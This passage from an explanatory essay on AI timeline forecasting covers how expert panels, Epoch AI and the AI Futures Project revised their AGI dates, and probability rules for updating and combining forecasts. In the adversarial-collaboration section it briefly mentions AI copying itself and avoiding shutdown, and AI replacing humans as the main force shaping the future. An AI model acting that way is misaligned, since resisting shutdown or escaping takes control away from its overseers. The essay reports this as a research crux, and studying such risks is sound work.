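| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd made the first two forecasts as a LEAP panellist in August 2025, and most of the panel expected even lower scores. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts underestimated it less.

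Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI arrived 28 years before the 2054 date, which was the median in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. LEAP's experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the yearly chance was constant from the summer of 2025, that works out to 6% a year, or about 7% by September 2026. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

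The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The six misses have a common cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, so forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue were all too low. The misses are therefore weaker evidence about the forecasters than six separate mistakes would be.

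A group with much shorter timelines forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, forecasting 1.1 against a result of 1.13, but too low on professional cybersecurity problems, forecasting 62% against a result of 82%. Despite their short timelines, they expected only $16 billion in annualised revenue from three leading companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

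Within that group, people who expected such machines by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, so the near and distant forecasts were related in the expected direction. After a year of results, those with longer timelines had been slightly more accurate, but by a margin small enough to be chance.

### Whether the distant forecasts moved too

LEAP provides one direct test. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panellists used the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to forecast AI's impact by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

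Over those nine months, AI passed many of the scores that panellists had expected for the end of 2026. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, who had underestimated progress most, raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

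A small change is reasonable for panellists who think benchmarks are a poor proxy. The scale is also coarse, and the institute has not published a similar before-and-after comparison for AGI dates.

The new answers may also be inconsistent. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their answers on AGI imply about a 22% chance of AGI by then. For both to hold, they must give at least a 13% chance to a future in which AI matters as much as agriculture did but most panellists still don't think AGI exists. That could happen if, for example, AI transforms science but remains poor at some office jobs. Still, 13% seems high for such a strange outcome. The comparison is inexact, though, because it mixes an average with medians.

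The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much further, and in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI companies automating their own research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to roughly 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing and staff.

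In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They judged that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the original scenario.

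These forecasters change their forecasts more than LEAP's panel does because they calculate the distant date from near-term measurements. This keeps their near-term and long-range forecasts consistent, but any error in the measurements carries over into the long-range forecast.

### Whether near-term questions explain long-range disagreement

If people disagree about the distant future because they expect different things by 2030, their views should converge as they see what happens by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a March 2024 study that tested this for the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study did not ask about AGI dates themselves.

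The institute recruited eleven people who were worried about this risk and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

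One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which dominate public arguments about timelines, were not strong cruxes.

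Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

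The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how much near-term results matter to AI experts in general. The institute also notes that a single question could hardly have closed the gap, because people who disagreed that much but agreed on a question that would settle the matter would probably have converged already.

In LEAP's ninth wave, experts' forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 depended heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

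But rapid progress in this sense is an extreme outcome. Suppose an expert gives it a 7% chance, in line with the AGI answers, and treats every other outcome as slow progress. Her current forecast for 2100 is then about 2.6%. It will rise by 7.4 points if progress is rapid and fall by 0.6 if it isn't, so it will move by about one point on average. Both results can therefore be right. Near-term events could change long-range views a great deal, but most experts consider the events that would do so unlikely.

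### Modest growth even after rapid progress

The experts' economic forecasts suggest a deeper disagreement with people who expect AGI soon. In the tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would happen by 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% annual growth for advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more.

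Developing economies would gain less. The median forecast for their growth in 2050 under rapid progress is close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. Some panellists argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so developing economies would lose their usual way of moving from low-productivity to high-productivity work.

At 5% a year, output doubles in about 14 years. In Christiano's picture of gradual takeoff, it doubles in four years and then in one. The experts' median forecast is for much slower growth than that, even twenty years after AI has supposedly matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical work. They may expect regulation, scarce resources or slow adoption to limit growth, or they may not have fully imagined the scenario. Either way, someone with these views could accept the shortest AGI timelines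 and still forecast a fairly ordinary economy in the 2030s.

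## How near-term results should change long-range forecasts

LEAP's panellists changed their forecasts for 2040 only slightly after AI beat most of their short-range forecasts, while the AI Futures Project moved its dates by years, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Probability theory limits how far anyone should expect to change their mind, so we can use it to look for mistakes in either response.

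### Today's forecast is the average of later ones

A hypothetical forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, she gives AI an 80% chance of passing a certain benchmark in 2027 and a 70% chance of reaching AGI by 2035. If it is slow, the chances are 30% and 20%. Her forecast for AGI by 2035 is therefore 45%. The benchmark result should change that forecast only by changing how likely she thinks fast progress is.

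| Result | Chance of this result | Fast world, given the result | AGI by 2035, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 55% | 73% | 56% |
| Miss | 45% | 22% | 31% |

Weighted by how likely each result is, the two later forecasts average back to the present one:

0.55 × 56.4% + 0.45 × 31.1% = 45%.

This is true because a pass and a miss together cover every future she considers possible. The same reasoning applies to any other evidence she might see. If she expects her forecast for AGI by 2035 to average 55% a year from now, over everything she might learn, she should already give it 55%.

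A forecaster can still coherently think her number is more likely to rise than to fall at the next update, provided that a fall would be larger. In an extreme case from *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023), a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99.

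Carlsmith derives limits on how much people should expect their probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to change, and the same limits apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so they should think there is at most a 14% chance that they will ever raise it to 50%. Similarly, if a forecaster is 80% sure that progress will continue through 2028, seeing it continue can multiply her probability of AGI by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25.

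Carlsmith thinks people break these limits because distant events feel unreal. Someone might be 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable, and know that she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her forecast should already be the weighted average, 42%, but she may say 10% if she goes by her gut. Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed, but he expected to be more worried than that when he saw it.

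The averaging rule applies to probabilities for a fixed date, but not to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 45% chance that it arrives in 2050, and will learn next year which is right. Her median is 2030 now. It has a 45% chance of moving to 2050 and no chance of moving earlier, so she can correctly expect it to get later on average.

### What makes a result informative

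The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result was in one world divided by how probable it was in the other. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In the example, a pass has a ratio of 80/30, or 2.7, so even odds on the fast world become 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. Other benchmarks would have moved the same forecaster by different amounts:

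| Chance of a pass in the fast and slow worlds | Likelihood ratio of a pass | AGI by 2035 after a pass | AGI by 2035 after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 2.7 | 56% | 31% |
| 95% and 85% | 1.1 | 46% | 33% |
| 8% and 6% | 1.3 | 49% | 45% |
| 20% and 1% | 20 | 68% | 42% |

If AI will probably pass in both worlds, only a miss is informative. The third row is easier to misread, because a pass would astonish everyone but barely help to tell the two worlds apart. Such a pass might be a reason to look for a third world that she hadn't considered.

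Many AI benchmarks resemble the second row. High scores can't settle an argument between two people who both expect them but disagree about what benchmarks measure, a difference Epoch AI sees between Lifland and Erdil. Once every new model passes a test, another pass provides no information. Several passes are also not always separate pieces of evidence. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to about 6, but if one new training method produced all ten, together they might provide little more evidence than a single result.

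In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that how much to update depends on what one had predicted. He found it impressive that the time horizon was doubling every four months, but he had expected this, so it did not change his forecast. Useful agents had arrived about a year early and revenue had grown faster than almost anyone foresaw, which both pointed to earlier AGI. An original mathematical proof by an OpenAI model was ambiguous evidence, because he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. AI's continued weakness at messy real-world work pointed to later AGI. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year.

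Wiblin would give much more weight to AI-run shops making a profit in competition with human managers, which he would take as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs. In his example, an AI manager called Luna had run a shop in San Francisco for about three months, and the shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. People who think AGI is near expect such shops to become profitable much sooner than people who think AI is good only at tasks with checkable answers, so the likelihood ratio is high. Wiblin also points out that nobody has a good measure of whether the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks is narrowing, though such a measure would distinguish between the long-range views better than most benchmarks do.

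### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A forecaster can satisfy the averaging rule on paper and still react too strongly to each piece of news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that doesn't require anyone to judge the news itself. If p is the probability of some event, then

movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all changes,

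uncertainty = p × (1 − p).

For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the benchmark example, both are about 0.016. A person who often changes her mind by a lot without becoming surer is probably overreacting, and one who becomes very sure after hardly changing her mind is probably underreacting.

If the person eventually learns the answer, total movement should on average equal her initial uncertainty. Someone who begins at 50% should therefore expect total movement of 0.25. A move from 30% to 60% adds 0.09, as does a move back, so three such moves already exceed the average. But total movement varies so much between histories that a single history can rarely prove anything. Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, which would take about thirty of these moves.

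The test has more power with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from an experiment and from betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone following AI sees many minor model releases and an occasional important result, so they could easily make both mistakes.

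The test requires probabilities for a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no similar limit exists for someone who reports only an expected value, because a small change in the probability of an extreme outcome can change that value a lot. A history of expected AGI dates therefore can't show by itself that a forecaster overreacted, however much the dates change.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

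The AI Futures Project has published an unusually complete history of its forecast dates. When it published its scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both later than 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, but the group kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group chose what it thought most likely on the main questions, then had to fill in details that were each unlikely.

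The table shows the two forecasters' medians for AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as its Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Most of the figures and reasons come from that group. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
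| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: early dates from the group's first models |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI help could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
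| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 |

In April 2026 the group also revised its medians for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention the rapid growth of coding agents, one of which was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to the views of company researchers, who still expected automated research sooner than the group did.

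By August, the medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes these dates as little changed but better supported, because three ways of extrapolating to the milestone gave similar results. It also made the forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. The group's earlier documents had implied an adjustment for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. The new condition could therefore explain part of any difference between the August dates and older ones.

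Lifland and colleagues made their largest revision on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

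In August, Lifland's median date for AI replacing engineers was January 2030. In November, he expected AI that could replace researchers in 2027. Replacing researchers is a harder milestone, so the two dates understate how far his forecast moved.

### Good updating or overreaction

The movement test can't show that the group overreacted. Converting Kokotajlo's medians into rough chances of AGI before 2028 gives something like 55%, 40%, 25%, 15%, 20%, 25% and then 60%. The squared changes add up to about 0.18. His uncertainty hardly fell over the same period, which is a mild sign of overreaction, but correct updating would often produce a path like this. It would take about fifteen such paths for his total movement to reach 2.69.

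The group's timelines lengthened in 2025 partly because it corrected mistakes in its forecast. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the group's first model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that including it added one to two years. The averaging rule assumes that a forecaster has already considered every possibility, so it barely applies to this kind of correction. In such cases, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number rather than staying close to the old one for consistency.

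The rest of the lengthening was a response to evidence, though people disagree about what that evidence showed. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% pace Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. The choice of metrics affects whether the same year counts for or against a short timeline.

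Kokotajlo's median moved later at every revision in 2025 and earlier at every one after January 2026. Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of underreaction, because a forecaster who fully accounted for the evidence at first would have no reason to keep moving the same way. But medians drift later in quiet years even without underreaction, and there are too few revisions to distinguish a habit of underreacting from chance.

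The November revision is the most exposed to overreaction, because the group says METR's report was the largest single influence on it. When a measurement contradicts a model that gave it a 4% chance, either could be wrong. Suppose an investigation like METR's would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report would then raise the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 25%. If the 10% were instead 2%, the chance would rise to more than 60%. The group's main calculation keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

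There are two good replies. First, the 4% came from a model that its developers never fully trusted, so METR's finding didn't need to be as strong as that figure suggests to change the forecast. Second, several simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues, which assume no further acceleration, still put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. However, some of these rely on Anthropic's own reports about its staff, so they aren't independent of the evidence they are meant to check. A large move towards earlier dates seems justified, but whether it should have been this large depends mostly on how much one trusts a single investigation of one company.

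### Greenblatt's longer timeline after faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in August 2025 even though AI was improving faster than before. In a post on GPT-5 for Redwood Research, he estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But he had thought it plausible that greatly expanding reinforcement learning would produce eight-hour horizons by then, and it hadn't.

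The year's results were evidence against a sudden leap and slight evidence for steady, fast progress rather than a plateau soon after GPT-4. The probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 therefore fell from 25% to 15%, while the probability by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. If automation has not arrived by the start of 2029, the chance that it arrives in the next four years hardly changed, going from 33% (25/75) to 35% (30/85).

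We can check the size of this revision with the averaging rule. Suppose Greenblatt had given the very fast year a 30% chance. For the original 25% to be the right average, seeing that year would have had to raise the forecast for 2029 to about 48%:

0.3 × 48% + 0.7 × 15% ≈ 25%.

That seems a reasonable response to eight-hour horizons in mid-2025. If it had seemed far too high, either the original 25% would have been too high or the cut to 15% would have been too large.

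Readers asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model. Greenblatt answered that most of the change came from the whole year's evidence, and that GPT-5's release was just the occasion for Redwood Research to write it up. Wiblin notes that the public saw GPT-5 as a massive flop even though it was exactly on the existing trend.

In 2026, new evidence led Greenblatt to forecast faster progress. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around twenty times as long. In his later post for Redwood Research, he identifies the earlier estimate as a mistake.

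Other people who became pessimistic about AI progress in 2025 also changed their minds. During that year, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. One reason, according to Wiblin, was that training on mathematics and code had not made models good at tasks such as booking a flight. An employee of an AI company thought this ruled out one route to very rapid gains. Capable agents then arrived within months because companies trained models directly on the work agents do. Wiblin had also argued that most of the recent gains came from letting models think for longer, at a cost that could not keep growing. He partly withdrew this argument by July, after an analysis found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person for the same task. Both observations were sound, but they were weaker evidence of a slowdown than people had thought, because companies had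 other ways to improve their models.

### When a passed test turns out to be weak

AI has passed many tests that people once thought would require general intelligence, yet AGI still hasn't arrived. One explanation is that the tests were too easy. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* defends this view by arguing that some problems reveal their full size only as people solve parts of them. Early computer scientists assumed that a chess program would have to think, because every chess player they knew could think. People could see that chess didn't require general intelligence only after programs won by searching through moves. Self-driving cars did well in a competition on a desert base in 2007, but sixteen years later their developers were still discovering new difficulties, such as people putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them.

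The argument is right that if AI passes a test without being AGI, passing wasn't enough for AGI. But the pass may still be evidence of progress. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a test is good. If it is good, AI has a 40% chance of passing, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% after a pass and 10% after a failure. If the test is poor, AI has an 80% chance of passing, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 25% either way.

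| | Before the test | After a pass | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test is good | 60% | 43% | 82% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 | 28% | 40% | 13% |

If an AI passes the test, the forecaster thinks less of the test but still raises her forecast for AGI from 28% to 40%. Her doubts about the test are a good reason to stop short of 60%, but not to stay at 28%.

The averaging rule also exposes a forecaster who uses the argument as a shield. Return to the first example, where a miss would have lowered the forecast from 45% to 31%. If she stays at 45% after a pass because the test "didn't really measure intelligence", her forecast beforehand should have been

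0.55 × 45% + 0.45 × 31% ≈ 39%.

A forecaster can dismiss an AI system's success on a test only if she would also have dismissed a failure on it. Someone who cites AI's failures as evidence for a long timeline but explains away each success has broken this rule, even if every explanation sounds reasonable.

A forecaster can legitimately revise the distance to AGI when she can explain how AI passed a test without the ability she cares about, and which other tasks it should therefore still fail. Second Thoughts met this standard. It observed that the tests AI was then passing required neither background knowledge of a particular job nor a long process of trying and revising, and concluded that AGI was probably decades away. Models have since completed software projects that take people a week and involve a lot of trying and revising, so the estimated distance should now shrink on that point.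 The point about background knowledge has held up better, since METR's tasks still require no familiarity with the project.

Changing definitions can also make forecast dates earlier. The AI Futures Project had to assemble Kokotajlo's early medians from statements about different milestones, and the entry for November 2023 is for the date by which AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. That is close to the group's present definition of AGI, but AI might do most remote jobs adequately before it matched the top expert in every field. A forecaster who switched from the top-expert standard to the remote-jobs standard could report a shorter timeline without having learned anything about AI. To separate the effect of the new definition from a change in her views about AI, she can answer the old question again on the day she adopts the new one.

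## Methods for combining forecasts across time horizons

The best evidence for what AI will do next year is rarely the best evidence for when AGI will arrive, so forecasters need a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The methods differ mainly in how many assumptions they require about how AI develops. The simplest combines two forecasts using a set of weights, while the most elaborate simulates AI research from today until AGI.

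### Weights that change with the horizon

Trend extrapolation works best for near dates. Epoch AI compared growth curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. The best curve needed two lines to cover just the few years since 2023, which is a reason not to extrapolate far. For distant dates, a forecaster can estimate the yearly chance of an event from the record of a reference class, meaning a set of comparable cases, as Davidson does with semi-informative priors.

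How fast should the weight on a trend fall? *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its forecasting model, suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long as it already has. Sevilla and Erdil's formula turns this into numbers. A trend that has held for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of holding for t more. Counting from the end of 2026, the two trends in time horizons would have these chances of still holding:

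| Trend | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start of 2019 | 80% | 67% | 47% |
| Since the start of 2024 | 60% | 43% | 25% |

A forecaster could therefore give the faster trend 60% of the weight for 2028 and 25% for 2035, with the rest going to the reference class.

She should apply these weights to hazard rates, not to cumulative probabilities. Suppose a benchmark trend suggests AI will stay well short of AGI for several years, so her trend-based hazards for 2027 to 2030 are 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%. Her reference class gives a constant 4% a year because it doesn't account for how far today's systems fall short. She relies on the trend through 2030 and on the reference class after that. The table compares two ways of making the switch.

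| Year | AGI by year end, joining cumulative figures | Hazard | AGI by year end, joining hazards | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 2030 | 7% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| 2031 | 18% | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| 2032 | 22% | 4% | 14% | 4% |

A forecaster might join the cumulative figures by using the trend's probabilities through 2030 and the reference class's from 2031. The trend gives a 7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and the reference class gives 15%. Switching curves adds the 8-point difference to 2031, so the hazard for that year (the chance that AGI arrives then if it hasn't already) jumps to 12%. A reader could easily mistake this for a prediction of a breakthrough, although neither source shows anything unusual in 2031. Joining the hazards instead removes the jump and lowers her estimated chance of AGI by 2040 from 44% to 38%.

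Switching gradually doesn't solve the problem if she still averages cumulative figures. Let F be the trend-based curve, G the reference-class curve and w the weight on the trend. The combined curve is wF + (1 − w)G, and it rises at the rate

wF′ + (1 − w)G′ + w′(F − G).

The last term comes entirely from the change in weights. While w is falling, this term adds probability if G is above F and subtracts it if F is above G. In the second case the combined curve may fall, which is impossible for the cumulative probability of a first arrival.

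Averaging the hazards avoids this. If the trend implies a 15% hazard in 2032 and has a one-in-three chance of still holding, the combined hazard is a little under 8%. Strictly, the weight should be the chance that the trend still holds given that AGI has not arrived. If the trend implied AGI in 2030, reaching 2032 without it would suggest that the trend had broken or that the threshold was further away than she thought.

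The main weakness of this method is that the weights and the reference class are matters of judgement. Davidson's comparisons alone suggest first-trial chances that differ by a factor of ten. Nobody can fit the weights to past cases, because AGI can first arrive only once.

### Repairing answers that don't fit together

A forecaster's answers may contradict each other, with no obvious way to tell which is wrong. In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed replacing such answers with the nearest coherent set. Predd and colleagues later extended the approach to large panels whose members answer only some of the questions.

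Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 25% chance of arriving from 2031 to 2040, and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall 15 points short. One way to reconcile them is to choose the consistent forecasts with the smallest sum of squared changes, which moves each answer by 5 points, to 15%, 30% and 45%.

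The repaired answers are certain to score better in total. The usual penalty for a probability forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Adding the penalties for the three answers gives:

| What happens | Original answers | Repaired answers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 1.1225 | 1.1150 |
| AGI from 2031 to 2040 | 0.8225 | 0.8150 |
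| No AGI by the end of 2040 | 0.3225 | 0.3150 |

The total penalty falls by 0.0075, the sum of the squared changes, in every case. This improvement is tiny, and if AGI does arrive by 2040, the changes will have made her answer to that question worse.

Equal changes also don't account for people usually knowing less about distant dates. If the forecaster thinks the error in her 2040 answer has four times the variance of the error in each of the others, that answer should change four times as much as each of them. It then falls by 10 points and the others rise by 2.5 each, giving 12.5%, 27.5% and 40%. This is more sensible if she is right about her errors, but the guarantee for the ordinary score no longer holds. If AGI arrived by 2030, her total penalty would be 1.20, worse than before the repair.

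Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2017) use the same idea to reconcile forecasts of a quantity at several time scales. Suppose a forecaster's quarterly model predicts that the best ECI score will rise by 5 points in each of the next four quarters, while her yearly model predicts a rise of 14 points over the same year. If the yearly error has four times the variance of a quarterly one, the yearly forecast rises to 17 and each quarterly forecast falls to 4.25. Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that reconciling forecasts made them more accurate, especially when it was unclear which model to use. One of their cases was demand at hospital emergency departments, where planners can use a long record of past errors to decide how much weight to give each forecast. An AGI forecaster can set weights this way for benchmark scores, but not for the date of AGI.

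Adjusting contradictory forecasts to make them coherent also hides the cause of the contradiction. For the AI Impacts questions about every task and every occupation, the nearest coherent dates would lie between 2047 and 2116, but if respondents misunderstood one of the questions, it is better to drop that question. A forecaster should therefore look for a mistake first, and spread only the disagreement she can't explain across the forecasts.

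### Whether coherence makes forecasts more accurate

Language models make it possible to test this on thousands of questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) took questions from forecasting sites and news articles and automatically generated related ones, such as a question's opposite or a conditional version. It put each question to a model separately and checked the answers against ten rules, including the averaging rule.

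They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could be sure of making by betting against the answers. For an event given probability p and its opposite given probability q, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Answers of 50% and 60% miss the correct total of 100% by 10 points and score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the limit for passing. Answers of 89% and 1% miss by the same amount but score 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits AGI forecasts for the next year or two, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters.

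More consistent models also made more accurate forecasts. For some of the rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy exceeded 0.9, while consistency under other rules was little guide to accuracy. But when Paleka and colleagues forced a model's answers to agree, the answers became more consistent only under the rules they had targeted, and accuracy did not improve.

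This is compatible with the guarantee for repaired answers, which covers the total score on a set of related questions and not the original question alone. It suggests that consistency is mostly a sign of good forecasting and not a cause of it. A forecaster who finds a contradiction learns that her reasoning has a fault somewhere, and rethinking the question may help her more than adjusting the numbers. The scored questions all resolved within a few months, by August 2024, and the models are now old. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will allow a test over a longer horizon.

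### Choosing near-term questions with conditional trees

Coherence rules apply to whatever questions a forecaster has answered. A conditional tree helps her choose better questions. To build one, she starts with the distant event and works back to nearer events that would change her forecast of it.

In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would change people's forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift the person's forecast. At first they asked about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years didn't suit people who expected fast progress, so they let interviewees choose their own. They then turned the suggestions into 75 questions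 with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecasts would change if it did or didn't happen.

A good question needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect. With uncertainty measured as p(1 − p), the share that a question is expected to remove is

c(1 − c)(a − b)² / (p(1 − p)),

where c is the chance of a yes, a and b are the distant forecasts after a yes and a no, and p is the distant forecast today. The next table applies this to three invented questions for someone who gives AGI a 45% chance by 2035.

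| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance | AGI by 2035 if yes | AGI by 2035 if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run shops regularly make a profit | 30% | 70% | 34% | 11% |
| AI runs a large company without human help | 2% | 95% | 44% | 2% |
| A new model passes a benchmark that is nearly solved | 95% | 46% | 26% | 1% |

She would learn most from asking about the shops. The second event would be the most dramatic, but asking about it is of little use because she is almost sure it won't happen.

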